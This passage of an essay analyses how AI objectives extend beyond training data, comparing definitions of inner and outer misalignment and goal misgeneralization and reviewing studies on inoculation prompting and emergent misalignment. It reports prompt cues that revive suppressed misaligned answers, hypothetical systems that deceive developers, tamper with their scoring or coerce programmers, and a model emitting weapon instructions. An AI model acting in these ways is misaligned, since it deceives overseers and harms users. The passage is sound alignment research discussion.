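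Wichers and colleagues reached a similar result in another paper, *Inoculation Prompting* (2025). They trained a model on playful, brief answers with an instruction to be brief, and the model kept nearly all the playfulness but almost none of the brevity. The more strongly an instruction brought out a trait before training, the more it tended to suppress that trait afterwards. Relying on such instructions is a weakness when the trait is harmful. In *Inoculation Adapters* (2026), they often failed to bring out the harmful behaviour, perhaps because the original model refused.

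Labels can play a similar part in the predictive stage, as Demski hoped. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) describes putting each web page's address in front of its text. With 33% less training data, a 1.6-billion-parameter model trained this way matched an ordinary model's average performance on a set of tasks. Experiments with scrambled addresses indicated that the labels help mainly by showing which texts share a source. A sentence can be grouped with text from every site that might have printed it or only with text from the site named in its label. The training data fit both groupings, and labelling makes the narrower one available to the model.

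However, training with metadata labels can make models worse at working out a text's source from a short prompt. *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (2025) found this using artificial grammars, where the experimenters knew the hidden source of each text. A model faces the same task when a user types the opening of a newspaper article without its web address.

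### Cues in the prompt

Inoculation can leave the unwanted behaviour in place for prompts that resemble the training examples. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were for fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. The poisonous recipes fit the classes of fish recipes, anything to do with the sea, and all answers. The model gave no misaligned answers when a user mentioned being bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when the user mentioned a fishing trip instead. The model was therefore following something like the class of texts about the sea.

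Format had a larger effect. After fine-tuning on a mixture of 90% insecure code and 10% ordinary helpful answers, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to ordinary questions less than 0.4% of the time. Instructing it to answer inside a Python template raised the rate to 25%, averaged over three seeds. GPT-4.1 showed the same pattern, with rates of at most 2.1% without the template and 43.3% with it. In models trained with inoculation, even an instruction that meant the opposite of the one used in training could bring the behaviour back if its form was similar.

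*Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) reports the same weakness in a method that uses an invented word as the cue. Negating the instruction or replacing the word with an English synonym often still produced misaligned behaviour, though the strength of the effect varied widely between seeds. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) finds that prompts that revive a suppressed behaviour put the model in an internal state close to its state during training. Similarity of internal state predicted the behaviour better than similarity of wording or meaning did, but the evidence is correlational and comes from two sizes of one model family.

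*Conditionalization confounds inoculation prompting results* offers a simpler explanation for some of inoculation's success. It argues that any fixed phrase in the training data can teach a model to behave one way when the phrase is present and another way when it isn't. Part of the improvement would then come from removing a familiar phrase at test time, whatever it meant. But Tan and colleagues found that a closely matched instruction that left out the relevant trait failed to prevent emergent misalignment, so meaning matters at least in that case.

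Commercial models show similar confusions. In *Chunky Post-Training* (2026), Murray and colleagues searched seven leading models for behaviours that appear in the wrong context, such as writing code or refusing a request, and found some in every model. Slightly rewording the prompts made relatively little difference, so the particular phrasing did not cause these behaviours.

A prompt can also change a model's behaviour substantially without any fine-tuning. *In context learning alone can induce weird generalisation*, by Berczi, Kim and colleagues, describes giving Llama 3.3 70B a list of harmless biographical facts about Hitler, written as questions and answers. Such a list could come from a history quiz or from an interview with Hitler. With about six facts, the model identified itself as Hitler half the time. With about ten, its score for good behaviour on unrelated questions fell from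 roughly 92 to 53.

### Predictable choices and correct choices

Results like these could eventually let a developer forecast what a model will do with an unfamiliar prompt, but people are not yet good at this. Ye and colleagues asked machine-learning researchers to read 64 of their datasets and pick a behaviour that each dataset would cause. The 21 researchers who passed an attention check were right 63% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A frontier language model was right 86% of the time, although many of its correct answers came from naming one behaviour that most of the datasets caused.

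Even a perfect forecast of how a model responds to unfamiliar inputs would not show that the model had used the right class. Li, Kaufmann and colleagues count a model as accurate on their test strings if it follows the nesting rule. A model that counts brackets therefore scores close to 0%, but it would have scored close to 100% if they had chosen the counting rule. The training data supported both rules. We also can't settle the matter by asking which rule most models learn. Weight decay pushes two-layer models towards nesting and three-layer models towards counting, but the number of layers doesn't change which strings are correct.

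Agreement among very different models is more impressive, but it doesn't establish how they should answer. In emergent misalignment, harmful answers spread from one subject to another in a regular way across models from several developers, yet nobody concludes that those models should give harmful answers. We can say that the BERT copies that matched words were wrong because English grammar determines whether the lawyer visited the doctor. That standard comes from outside the training loss and would still apply if all 100 copies had failed.

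A good record gives us some reason to trust an inductive bias. The same tendencies that fill the gaps in the training data also let a model predict that an invented glass object will probably break when dropped, and they work well on most new sentences. If a hundred models with good records all gave a disaster in the 2035 article a probability near 0.1, we could be fairly confident that the next such model would do the same. But those records would come from texts with real continuations or questions with known answers, so a hundred models that all gave 0.6 could have equally good records.

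## What each definition of misgeneralization assumes

Most definitions of misgeneralization compare a model's behaviour with its training objective, or with a goal the objective was supposed to express, rather than with an outside standard like the grammar in the BERT experiment. They make this comparison on inputs that training never scored. Each therefore relies on an extension of the objective, a rule for scoring behaviour on those inputs, but few of them specify the rule.

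### A learned goal and a base objective

Hubinger and colleagues consider models that search through possible outputs or plans and pick those that score well by a criterion represented inside the model, which they call the mesa-objective. A bottle cap has no mesa-objective, because it keeps water in a bottle without searching for ways to do so. In their terms, outer alignment is agreement between the base objective and what the programmers intend, and inner alignment is agreement between the base objective and the mesa-objective. Pseudo-alignment is therefore a failure of inner alignment that appears only outside the training data.

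"Risks from Learned Optimization" gives the example of an agent trained to navigate mazes in which every door is red. The base objective gives 1 for reaching a door and 0 otherwise. During training, a rule that gave 1 for reaching anything red would produce the same scores. In a maze with blue doors and a few red objects that aren't doors, the agent might still go to the door, which would be robust alignment. It might instead go to a red object, which would show that it was pseudo-aligned. It might also get lost.

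We can tell these outcomes apart because the example states its base objective as a formula about doors, which still applies when the door is blue. If we had only the agent's scores from training, both formulas would fit them, and we couldn't tell which was the base objective. In practice we also have the program that computed the scores, and we can run it in the new maze. A program also computes a language model's loss, but it needs the recorded continuation as an input. Kokotajlo's 2035 article has no recorded continuation, so the program can't compute a loss for it.

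### The training distribution as part of the objective

In *“Inner Alignment Failures” Which Are Actually Outer Alignment Failures* (2020), John Wentworth treats an objective and the situations in which training applies it as a unit. Outer alignment then requires that every system that does well in training also does well in use. If even one doesn't, outer alignment has failed, whether or not that system has a goal of its own.

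A policy is a rule for choosing actions. Suppose outer alignment means that the policy with the highest expected total reward, averaged over the training distribution, does what we want. Suppose also that training produces a policy that behaves badly. If that policy has the highest expected reward, outer alignment has failed. If another policy has a higher expected reward, training failed to find it. So, given outer alignment, bad behaviour can only come from imperfect optimization.

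Wentworth illustrates this with evolution, which selected our ancestors for reproductive fitness. Wanting birth control didn't reduce their fitness because there were no birth control pills, so its effect on fitness today is an outer failure. Masturbation was always available and presumably wasted some effort, so a fully optimized human wouldn't do it, which makes it an inner failure. The most serious inner failures exploit flaws in the selection process, as some genes do by raising their own chance of being inherited while harming the organism.

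The proof implies that a language model's training loss is not outer aligned if the training data leaves out any prompt with an unacceptable answer. In the toy example, models A and B both had the lowest possible loss but made opposite predictions about the reactor. Whichever prediction we want, one of these optimal models makes the opposite one.

I think the proof is valid, and its advantage is that it never uses the loss on a new prompt. But it does use "what we want" on that prompt. Someone who wants a forecast of the news and someone who wants a good story will disagree about which models behave badly, so the choice of reference class now depends on what the people using the model want instead of on the objective.

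Richard Ngo, another AI safety researcher, objected that no training environment is identical to the world where the system will be used, so Wentworth's definition would count any problem that first appears in use as an outer failure, and in practice that would be every problem. Another commenter noted that even a small difference would be enough to cause this. If every training input came with a 0 and every later input with a 1, a system could behave well when it received a 0 and badly when it received a 1. Wentworth replied that the environments don't need to match, as long as the system can cope with the kinds of change we care about.

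Ngo preferred to call bad behaviour an outer failure if the training reward function, "or a natural generalisation of it", would have rewarded it highly. The quoted phrase extends the reward function beyond the training data. For a predictor's training loss, "score it as news" and "score it as a future-dated text" are both natural generalizations.

In a later update to the post, Wentworth explains that the others count generalization errors as inner failures and leave them out of outer alignment. In their terms, the argument is that outer alignment, no generalization error and full optimization together give an aligned system. Wentworth found these definitions reasonable but the names misleading. The update makes the argument easier to accept, but "no generalization error" still assumes a standard for the new inputs.

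### Perfect training on infinite data

Much of the disagreement was about which distribution the average in Wentworth's proof should cover. Hubinger had meant all data, not just the training data. His *Clarifying inner alignment terminology* (2020), published during the argument, calls an objective outer aligned if every model that performs optimally on it, in the limit of perfect training and infinite data, is trying to do what people want. Maximizing paperclips fails this test because more data wouldn't make it a good objective. If the objective passes but the model still pursues something else on new inputs, the failure is in "objective robustness", or in inner alignment if the model has a mesa-objective.

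Ngo asked which distribution the infinite data would come from. Hubinger added a footnote saying the model should have optimal loss on every data point it ever encounters. Ngo pointed out that a model only ever encounters finitely many, so it could meet this condition by memorizing the answers, and suggested "could ever encounter" instead. Hubinger thought this was stronger than necessary and harder to define, since it depends on a counterfactual. He wanted to include only the inputs the model is actually given, in training or in use. Another commenter replied that a model that memorizes the answers would then always be optimal, and if such a model isn't trying to do what people want, no objective could be outer aligned.

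Hubinger's restriction to actual inputs avoids some awkward counterfactuals, but it doesn't help with the 2035 article. A user really typed the article, so it is one of the inputs the model encounters, and its optimal loss is still missing. Hubinger acknowledged a similar problem for agents, whose original reward function might not be well defined over the whole world, and accepted that outer alignment starts to break down as a concept in such cases.

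The proportions of the data matter as well. Hubinger thought they wouldn't in supervised learning, where every input has a label, because a perfect model gets each case right however rare it is. Wentworth's counterexample was a system that diagnoses cancer from MRI scans. With unlimited data, two patients would sometimes have identical scans when only one had cancer. The system must give both the same prediction, and the best prediction depends on how often such scans come from patients with cancer. In an invented example, 10% of patients with a given scan have cancer in the training hospitals, and 60% do in the hospitals that later use the system. The best prediction is a 15% chance of cancer if cases from the training hospitals make up 90% of the data, and a 55% chance if they make up 10%.

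Hubinger answered that he wanted a definition that sets aside problems of generalization, so he was content to suppose that each input has one correct label. That assumption is harmless for some tasks but not for text, because "She opened the door and saw" has many correct continuations, and a model can't give each of them a probability of 1.

Rohin Shah, who later led the work on goal misgeneralization, raised a different difficulty. His example is a reward function that gives 100 points for stepping on lava, although there is no lava in training. If infinite data means endless levels without lava, the reward function encourages only good behaviour, so it counts as outer aligned. A policy that walks into lava whenever it can also does well by that reward function, so it counts as inner aligned. These tests would catch the problem only if the infinite data included every possible situation.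 Shah preferred to define outer alignment by good behaviour on the training distribution alone, and inner alignment by the trained policy's behaviour in use. The objective then doesn't have to cover every situation, but we still have to be able to recognize good behaviour in use.

The universal prior, a distribution over all possible texts that favours those that short computer programs can produce, could fill the gaps for a predictor. Participants in these debates have suggested that perfect prediction would amount to starting from this prior and updating on the data. The prior gives every prompt a best prediction, including the 2035 article. However, a program's length depends on the programming language, and two languages can rank the possible continuations of one article differently, so someone has to choose the language, as with Carnap's method.

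### The original reward in a new environment

Ngo's *Outer vs inner misalignment* (2022) sets out the test that many researchers use. We train a policy until it gets high reward, then put it in a new environment without further training. If it behaves competently but undesirably there, the failure is outer if it gets high reward and inner if it gets low reward. Inner failure is also called goal misgeneralization. The test requires us to evaluate the original reward function in the new environment. Ngo thinks this makes sense when the two environments are similar, such as playing Go against a program and then against a person. After a big change, there may be many reasonable ways to extend the reward function, which makes the distinction less clear.

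The 2035 article shows this blurring, because the same model and user can give an inner or an outer failure depending on how we extend the loss. Suppose the user wants real news, and the model gives a disaster a probability of 0.6. If we treat the article as news, the model scores badly, so the failure is inner. If we treat it as a future-dated text, the model gets the best possible score but the user is still unhappy, so the failure is outer.

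The best-known experiment of this kind avoids the difficulty. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained an agent to play CoinRun, a simple video game in which a character starts at the left of a level and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The coin is worth 10 points, and nothing else is worth any. Training lasted 200 million steps on 100,000 levels, always with the coin at the right-hand end, next to a wall. When they then moved the coin to random places, the agent still dodged the obstacles but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

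Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment with ten training runs, testing each agent on 1,000 games. The agents scored almost the same when the moved coin was invisible, which suggests that they usually reached it by accident. Langosco and colleagues found that their agent did slightly better than one that couldn't see the coin. Both groups largely fixed the problem by making training more varied. Putting the coin in a random place in 2% of the training levels made a large difference.

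Langosco and colleagues also tried to find out which objective the agent was pursuing. Both "move right" and "go to the wall" fit the training levels, so they built levels with an end wall that the agent could pass through. The agent passed through all 114 times it reached the wall. But the component that estimates future reward gave its highest values just before the wall, so different parts of the same agent had generalized differently from the same training data.

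Nobody disputes that this agent did badly, because the reward is a few lines of code that can check whether the character has touched the coin, wherever the coin is. The training record alone would not be enough to show that the agent did badly. Suppose the programmers had instead rewarded the character for reaching the spot beside the end wall. With the same random seed, every reward in training would have been the same, and training would have produced an identical agent. Yet we would say that this agent generalized perfectly when the coin moved, only because the code behind its reward was different.

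Code can also leave the objective undetermined outside the training data. In another of their experiments, the agent learned to find a yellow diagonal line in a maze, and then had to choose between a red line and a yellow gem. It chose the gem in 89% of the 102 trials that forced a real choice. Neither object is a yellow line, so Langosco and colleagues call this misgeneralization only *if* the agent is meant to collect lines and not gems. I think they are unusually candid here, because the condition shows that they are choosing how the objective extends to new objects.

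Under Langosco and colleagues' formal definition, a policy misgeneralizes its goal if it earns low reward in the new environment and its behaviour looks more like the pursuit of some goal than like a fixed set of reactions. To check the second condition, they compare how probable the observed path is under a list of possible goals and under a range of fixed reaction rules. In a test on a 20-by-20 grid, an agent that kept going to the goal's old position had a 0.9999 probability of being goal-directed, while one that moved at random had a probability of 0.07. The list of goals matters because any behaviour is optimal under some objective. Hubinger and colleagues note that even a bottle cap perfectly fulfils the objective of behaving like a bottle cap. Langosco and colleagues concede that a useful list is hard to write for anything complicated.

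The definition from Shah and colleagues covers more than agents that learn from rewards. It requires that the model could achieve the intended goal in the new setting, but that its behaviour there fits some other goal instead. A model counts as capable of a task if a little tuning would make it do the task well. The intended goal comes from the scoring function used in training, so this function has to cover the new setting too.

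In one of their examples, they gave Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters, ten examples of a computer working out sums such as *x* + *y* − 3 after asking a person for the two unknown values. When they then gave it 6 + 2, which has no unknowns, it asked for the value of 6. This was plainly wrong, because the prompt included an instruction to give the answer once it had all the values. But it may not have been a bad prediction of the text, since the computer's first line was a question in all ten examples and a reader might well have expected another. They judged the response to be misgeneralization based on arithmetic and the written instruction, not on log loss.

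### Raters, reward models and written rules

Developers of assistants can't use a simple programmed check, such as whether an agent reached a coin, so they use human judgement. People can judge answers to questions that nobody asked in training, so their judgement extends the objective beyond the training data far more flexibly than a program does. It doesn't settle the objective when people disagree or when their answers depend on the instructions they were given.

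InstructGPT, an early OpenAI assistant, gave detailed advice on stealing from a grocery shop. Shah and colleagues suspected misgeneralization because training had mostly covered innocent questions, where an informative answer is also harmless. But OpenAI had told its raters during training to put helpfulness ahead of harmlessness, so they might have approved of the advice. One of InstructGPT's creators guessed that some raters would have preferred the harmful answer and others would not. Shah and colleagues therefore list the case only as a possible example of misgeneralization.

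In 2023, Shah described a quiz that illustrates the same problem. An AI system proposes changes to software, and programmers reward it by accepting the useful ones, which they always identify correctly. After training, the system forces people to spend their days accepting useless changes. Most of the more than ten alignment researchers who took the quiz called this an outer failure. In a second version, the system had written useful code in training only to trick people, and nearly everyone called that an inner failure. But the second version only adds detail to the first, so the first can't clearly be an outer failure.

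According to Shah, the distinction is hard to apply because we don't know what reward the system would have received in situations that never arose. Every reward in training fits two possible objectives. If the objective was the programmers' opinion of how useful a change is, the forced acceptances score badly and the failure is inner. If it was the chance that a programmer clicks "accept", they score well and the failure is outer. Shah exempts CoinRun because people agree on what its program would do, and advises against trying to classify every failure as inner or outer.

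We could limit the situations that raters have to judge. *On the Confusion between Inner and Outer Misalignment* calls the process that provides rewards outer aligned if outcomes would be good enough when the actual AI system maximized its reward as well as it could. This is a much weaker condition than requiring good outcomes under unlimited optimization, and it lets a developer ignore situations that the system could never bring about. However, the paper defines inner alignment as robustly trying to maximize the reward even in novel circumstances, so the process still has to supply a reward in those circumstances, including the 2035 article, which a user can easily bring about by typing it.

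Even raters who agreed completely couldn't supply the missing loss. They could say which continuation of the article they like best or find most plausible. That would be a good objective, but the model's predictive training used a different one.

Developers also train a second model, called a reward model, on people's judgements. It can score any text, so like the code in CoinRun it covers every case outside the training data, but its score for an unfamiliar text depends on its own inductive bias. Like the three small programs with a date clue and a style clue, several reward models could give the same ranking for every comparison that people made and still score a new answer differently.

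A developer can fix the base objective by declaring that it is the reward model used in training. We can then measure any departure from it, but a departure may be an improvement. For example, the assistant might refuse to give a dangerous answer that the reward model would wrongly score highly. Ngo requires the behaviour to be undesirable for a similar reason, since otherwise a model could count as inner misaligned while doing what people value overall. But then we have to ask people whether a departure is undesirable, so the reward model isn't the final standard.

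The remaining option is to write down what the model should do. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, argue that we apparently can't state the difference between right and wrong behaviour formally without listing every possible case. They compare the task to writing laws without loopholes. A rule such as "continue any article with a newspaper's headline as news, whatever its date" can cover the cases its author thought of, but it is less help when a user pastes in a short story that opens with a newspaper article from 2035. A developer can decide what the rule means there, as a judge does with an unclear law, but that decision extends the rule and can't be derived from it.

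Bengio and colleagues distinguish misspecification, in which people state a goal badly and leave it open to several interpretations, from misgeneralization, which can happen even if they state it perfectly. The distinction is useful when a specification clearly covers the case. But if they are right that a specification can't list every case, some inputs will always allow more than one reading of it. When a model picks the reading we dislike on such an input, both labels fit equally well.

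### A true goal by stipulation

Mathematical treatments avoid these problems by defining the goals and situations in advance. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, stipulate a true goal, a proxy goal, and separate distributions of situations for training and use. In their illustration, a mouse searches mazes for cheese that is usually in the top-left corner. The true goal is to reach the cheese, and the proxy goal is to reach the corner.

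A maze is non-distinguishing if every policy that is best for the proxy is also best for the true goal. It is *C*-distinguishing if some policy that is best for the proxy falls more than *C* short of the best possible return on the true goal. The return is the total reward, with later rewards counting for less. The share of *C*-distinguishing mazes is α in training and β in use, where β is larger than α. All other mazes are non-distinguishing.

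Suppose returns lie between 0 and 1, α is 0.01, β is 0.9 and *C* is 0.5. A mouse that always goes to the corner loses nothing in 99% of the training mazes and at most 1 in the others, so its average return is within 0.01 of the best. A training process that only gets within 0.01 of the optimum could produce this mouse. In use, the mouse can lose more than 0.5 in 90% of the mazes, or more than 0.45 on average. In the general theorem, if training gets within ε of the optimum and α is at most ε, it can produce a policy whose average return in use is more than β*C* below the best.

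The proposed remedy is to train against an adversary that picks the mazes with the highest regret, the gap between the policy's return and the best possible return in that maze. If the mouse ignores the cheese, the adversary moves the cheese away from the corner. A policy that can see the whole maze could in principle have zero regret in every maze. A policy that comes within ε of this ideal has a regret of at most ε in every maze, and so in any mixture of mazes. In experiments, existing regret-based methods reduced misgeneralization compared with standard training but didn't always prevent it.

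This improves on waiting for failures to appear, but Abdel Sadek and colleagues acknowledge that it assumes the developer can train in the distinguishing situations and has a reliable reward for the true goal there. They accept that rewards may be wrong in such rare cases, and suggest that future methods could treat the true goal as uncertain in them.

For a language model, the adversary would search for prompts on which the model's loss is furthest above the minimum. On the 2035 article, a prediction of 0.6 has a regret of zero if the reference class is future-dated texts and 0.55 if it is newspaper articles. Without a fixed reference class, the adversary can't tell whether this is the model's worst mistake or one of its best predictions.

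A newer definition, in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026), also assumes that someone has already chosen the true goal, as the definition by Abdel Sadek and colleagues does. The paper starts with a training objective and a second objective that can't be distinguished from it in the training environments, and proves that training may produce an agent that pursues the second objective in new environments. Its standard for a serious difference between the objectives is stricter, because *every* policy that is best for the second objective must do very badly by the first, whereas Abdel Sadek and colleagues require only one such policy.

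### A moved coin and an unwritten article

Under most of the definitions, something went wrong in CoinRun, although the name for it varies. The table compares that case with a language model that assigns a disaster a probability of 0.6 in the 2035 article.

| Definition | What extends the objective | The agent runs past the moved coin | The model predicts a disaster with probability 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
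| Hubinger and colleagues | The base objective, applied off the training data | Pseudo-alignment, if the agent has an internal objective | Undefined unless the base objective covers the article |
| Wentworth, before the update | Nothing, but we must know what people want in use | Outer failure, if the agent was optimal in training | Outer failure if people want news and the model was optimal in training |
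| Hubinger's 2020 post | Infinite data, including data from use | Failure of objective robustness | Depends on how such articles continue in the infinite data |
| Ngo | The original reward, evaluated in the new environment | Inner failure | For a user who wants news, inner if we score the article as news and outer if we score it as a future-dated text |
| Langosco and colleagues | The reward program | Goal misgeneralization | No reward to call high or low |
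| Shah and colleagues | The scoring function, applied to the new setting | Goal misgeneralization, if a little tuning would make the agent fetch the coin | Goal misgeneralization if we score the article as news, a little tuning would correct the prediction and the behaviour fits another goal |
| Abdel Sadek and colleagues | A stipulated true goal | Goal misgeneralization, with the coin as the true goal | Goal misgeneralization if we stipulate that the true goal is to predict news and the model pursues a proxy |

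## Defining misgeneralization without a single correct objective

A developer can always stipulate the right prediction for an unfamiliar prompt, just as the mathematical treatments stipulate true goals. Other researchers have looked for a definition of misgeneralization that works without one correct extension of the objective, or for something to use in its place. We can try their proposals on two cases. The first is Kokotajlo's model, which predicts the weather sensibly in articles dated up to 2019 and completes every later one with instructions for making a weapon. The second is the model that gives a disaster a probability of 0.6 in the newspaper article dated 2035. That probability is ideal if the article counts as a future-dated text and poor if it counts as news.

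### Departing from every reasonable reading

Kokotajlo suggested admitting that the base objective is ambiguous and listing several reasonable readings of it. A model that departs from all of them is then misaligned, whichever reading we prefer. He thought the classic arguments for worrying about inner alignment would still apply, because they make it plausible that a model could depart from every reading.

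The weapon model seems to be a clear case of misgeneralization. Suppose it gives weapon instructions a probability of 0.99 after a weather report dated 2035, leaving 0.01 for everything else. Its loss is then at least 4.6 whenever something else follows. Weapon instructions rarely follow a weather report in either newspapers or stories about the future, so the model's loss is usually high whichever of the two is the reference class.

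However, two of Kokotajlo's four original readings give no score for prompts outside OpenAI's dataset, so the weapon model can't score badly under them. The proposal works only if we leave those two out, although Kokotajlo considered them the closest to what OpenAI did.

We also have to decide how much worse than the best possible prediction a model's prediction must be to count as a departure. The table shows the excess loss (a model's expected loss minus the lowest possible expected loss) for four predictions about the 2035 article.

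| Probability given to a disaster | Excess loss if the article counts as news | Excess loss if it counts as a future-dated text |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0 | 0.75 |
| 0.35 | 0.17 | 0.13 |
| 0.6 | 0.55 | 0 |
| 0.95 | 2.38 | 0.56 |

If any excess loss counts as a departure, the cautious compromise of 0.35 departs from both readings, while the more extreme prediction of 0.6 departs from only one. The compromise would then count as misaligned and 0.6 would not, which seems backwards. With a tolerance of 0.2, only 0.95 departs from both readings, which is more sensible. With a tolerance of 0.6, none of the four predictions departs from both.

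Kokotajlo also argued that the number of readings is a reason to take inner alignment problems seriously. If a sceptic expected a trained model simply to try to maximize whatever its developers trained it on, he would ask what that is. It could be predictive accuracy in general, accuracy on texts like those in the dataset, or the recorded score itself, in which case the model would tamper with the scoring if it could. Whichever the sceptic chose, the model might plausibly have learned one of the others.

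This is a good reply to someone confident that training produces one particular goal. But the number of readings is a poor measure of danger, because anyone can invent more and many of the differences are harmless. A model that treats the 2035 article as news is about as safe as one that treats it as fiction. A model whose objective is a high recorded score is more worrying, and would be just as worrying if there were only two readings.

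Adding readings also makes Kokotajlo's test for misalignment harder to fail, because a model fails only if it departs from all of them. Fewer models do well on every reading too, so more fall in between, like the one that predicts 0.6, and get no verdict.

### A rule borrowed from vague words

Kokotajlo's test resembles supervaluationism, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes as the most respected theory of vagueness. The philosopher Kit Fine took this approach in *Vagueness, Truth and Logic* (1975), proposing that a vague sentence is true if it is true on every acceptable way of making its words completely precise, and false if it is false on every one. If Herbert has thinning hair, "Herbert is bald" may be neither true nor false, because some acceptable definitions of "bald" include him and others don't.

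Fine distinguishes a word with too little meaning from a word with too much. In one of his examples, a number is "nice" if it is greater than 15 and not nice if it is less than 13, which leaves 13, 14 and 15 undecided. Another version of "nice" has two complete definitions that disagree about 15. The record of a training run is like the first version, since it scores some prompts and omits the rest. Kokotajlo's list of readings is more like the second. Fine applies the same test for truth to both kinds of word.

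The test can settle a combination of claims without settling each claim separately. Fine's example is a blob of colour on the border between pink and red. "The blob is pink" and "the blob is red" are each neither true nor false, but "the blob is pink or red" is true wherever we draw the line. In the same way, suppose one copy of a model predicts 0.1 for the 2035 article and another predicts 0.6. With a tolerance of 0.2, the second does badly if the article is news, and the first does badly if it is a future-dated text. So at least one copy does badly on either reading, though we can't say which.

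This is useful because a developer who trains several copies can find a definite fault without choosing a reading. But the result depends on which readings we accept. If we also accept one on which 30% of such articles turn to a disaster, both copies come within 0.2 of the best prediction on that reading, and we no longer find a fault.

Someone therefore has to decide which readings are acceptable. Fine's theory doesn't settle this, since it officially treats "admissible" as an undefined basic notion. Ordinary usage limits the acceptable definitions of "bald", because no competent speaker would accept one that includes a man with a full head of hair. "GPT-3's base objective", a phrase that a few researchers argued about online, has no comparable usage. If we accepted every reading, one would score each model against its own predictions, so no model could depart from all of them. Even a sensible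 list will have borderline members. For example, if we accepted a reading based on disaster fiction, where perhaps 95% of texts turn to a disaster, the model that predicts 0.95 would not count as misgeneralizing.

Michael Tye has objected to this way of treating ambiguous sentences. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he thinks that a sentence's being true on each of its meanings shows only that it would have been true if someone had picked one. By the same argument, the weapon model isn't yet misaligned, because nobody has picked an objective. The objection matters little in practice, since a developer who knows that the model would be misaligned under every acceptable objective already has enough reason not to release it.

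A rival theory, subvaluationism, counts a sentence as true if it is true on at least one acceptable sharpening. The model that predicts 0.6 would then be both misaligned and not misaligned. Fine suspects that the dispute between the two theories may be purely verbal, but they suggest different policies for a developer, who could reject a model only if it does badly on every reading or investigate it if it does badly on any. Under the second policy, a longer list of readings leads to more investigations. This policy seems better when a mistake would be serious and an investigation takes little work.

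Courts face a related difficulty because judges must rule even on borderline cases. The encyclopedia describes Hrafn Asgeirsson's view that a judge is no better than anyone else at telling whether a borderline case *is* drunk driving. But people who know what the legislators intended may be better at telling whether it *should count* as drunk driving. The corresponding approach to the 0.6 prediction is to ask what the model's developers wanted.

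### Saying what kind of model is wanted

Hubinger told Kokotajlo that "What is GPT-3's base objective?" is the wrong question and that he would ask for GPT-3's training story instead. A training story has two parts. The training goal describes the model the developers hope to get, ideally including how it works internally. The training rationale explains why training should produce that model rather than another, such as one that deceives its developers.

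Hubinger did not want to abandon the older terms, and he still thinks "base objective" is useful when developers want a model that optimizes the objective they specified. With large language models, they usually want something else. In his view, most of the optimism about these models rests on the hope that they will generalize in better ways than just trying to predict accurately. If so, it is true but unhelpful to point out that a model might not have learned to minimize its log loss, because nobody wanted it to.

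Suppose a developer writes, "The model should continue a newspaper article as a newspaper of that date would." The weapon model then fails. The model that predicts 0.6 also fails if newspapers in 2035 still write about disasters as often as they used to. If the goal had been to write like a typical web page from 2019, 0.6 could be right. The verdict in the second case therefore depends on what the developers intended, and two companies could correctly reach opposite verdicts on identical models. If the developers never thought about future-dated articles, the training goal doesn't settle the case either.

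Kokotajlo liked the idea of training stories but worried that people would use its ambiguity to convince themselves of "happy fairy tales". Under the older approach, anyone building a powerful AI has to face the fact that they haven't solved outer alignment, because a philosopher can easily find differences between the programmed objective and human values. With a training story, he expected many developers to offer sophisticated versions of "It just does what I meant it to do". Another participant replied that wishful thinking was already a danger, and that the word "story" makes it more obvious. Kokotajlo conceded that his intuition was based on little experience.

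His worry seems reasonable, especially if developers write the goal after seeing what the model does. A developer who finds that a model predicts 0.6 can always say they wanted fiction. This would be harder if they had written down the goal before training, with some unfamiliar prompts and the answers that would count as failures. It wouldn't help with prompts nobody thought of, which is the difficulty Bengio and colleagues raised about written rules.

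The AI safety researcher Alex Turner takes a more radical view in *Inner and outer alignment decompose one hard problem* (2022). Turner thinks a loss function is a tool for changing a network during training, not a representation of a goal, so it is a mistake to ask whether it is "aligned" with one. In the same way, a chisel shapes a block of stone but doesn't have to look like the statue. A trainer teaching a dog to stand on its hind legs, for example, may first give it treats for just lifting its front paws. Those treats are a good way to teach the dog to stand, even though the trainer doesn't want a dog that only lifts its paws a little.

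Turner separates four things people mean when they talk about loss. Turner considers two of them clear enough to keep, the computation a machine carries out and the mathematical function it implements. The third is a loss function that "represents" what people want, and Turner would drop this usage. The fourth is a model that "cares about" its loss, and Turner would always spell out what that means, because a model might care about the number stored in the computer or about predicting text well, and these could lead to very different behaviour.

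On this view, nobody has to supply the missing loss for the 2035 article. The loss affected the model during training, and a score that nobody computed had no effect. StellaAthena reached a similar conclusion about training signals, but Turner also explains what to study instead, namely how those signals shaped what the model learned.

Turner also denies that departing from the training signal is a fault. The brain has circuits that reward us for things like sugar, but people come to value much else, and a soldier who throws himself on a grenade to save his friends isn't pursuing reward. Turner contrasts him with a woman who had an electrode in her brain to relieve chronic pain. She found the stimulation so pleasurable that she spent whole days on it and neglected her family. If human values came from departures like the soldier's, an AI system with good values might also depart from its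 reward. The comparison depends on how similar brains and artificial networks are, but it shows that we can't call a departure bad without some other standard.

One reply to Turner is that it still helps to ask whether bad behaviour would get a high loss, because training tends to correct behaviour that does. A model with a low loss across many training environments will also probably have a low loss in others. The first point holds wherever training continues. The second assumes that the loss has a value in the other environments. It has one for a new page of ordinary text, but not for the unwritten half of the 2035 article.

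### Looking for the cause of a failure

Ngo's *Outer vs inner misalignment* also gives a definition that doesn't require evaluating the original reward in the new environment. If a model misbehaves there without further training, its behaviour depends on the rewards it received in training and on its inductive biases, but not on how we would score it now. Ngo therefore calls the failure outer misalignment if incorrect training rewards were the main cause, and inner misalignment if inductive biases were.

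Both factors contribute to everything a model does, so Ngo suggests measuring how much the training rewards would have had to change to prevent the failure. The failure is clearly outer if correcting a few examples would have prevented it, and clearly inner if a strong bias would have produced the same misbehaviour after almost any correction. In CoinRun, every training reward was correct, because the character had reached the coin. By this definition, we can therefore classify the agent's failure to fetch the moved coin as inner without knowing what the reward program would return in the new levels.

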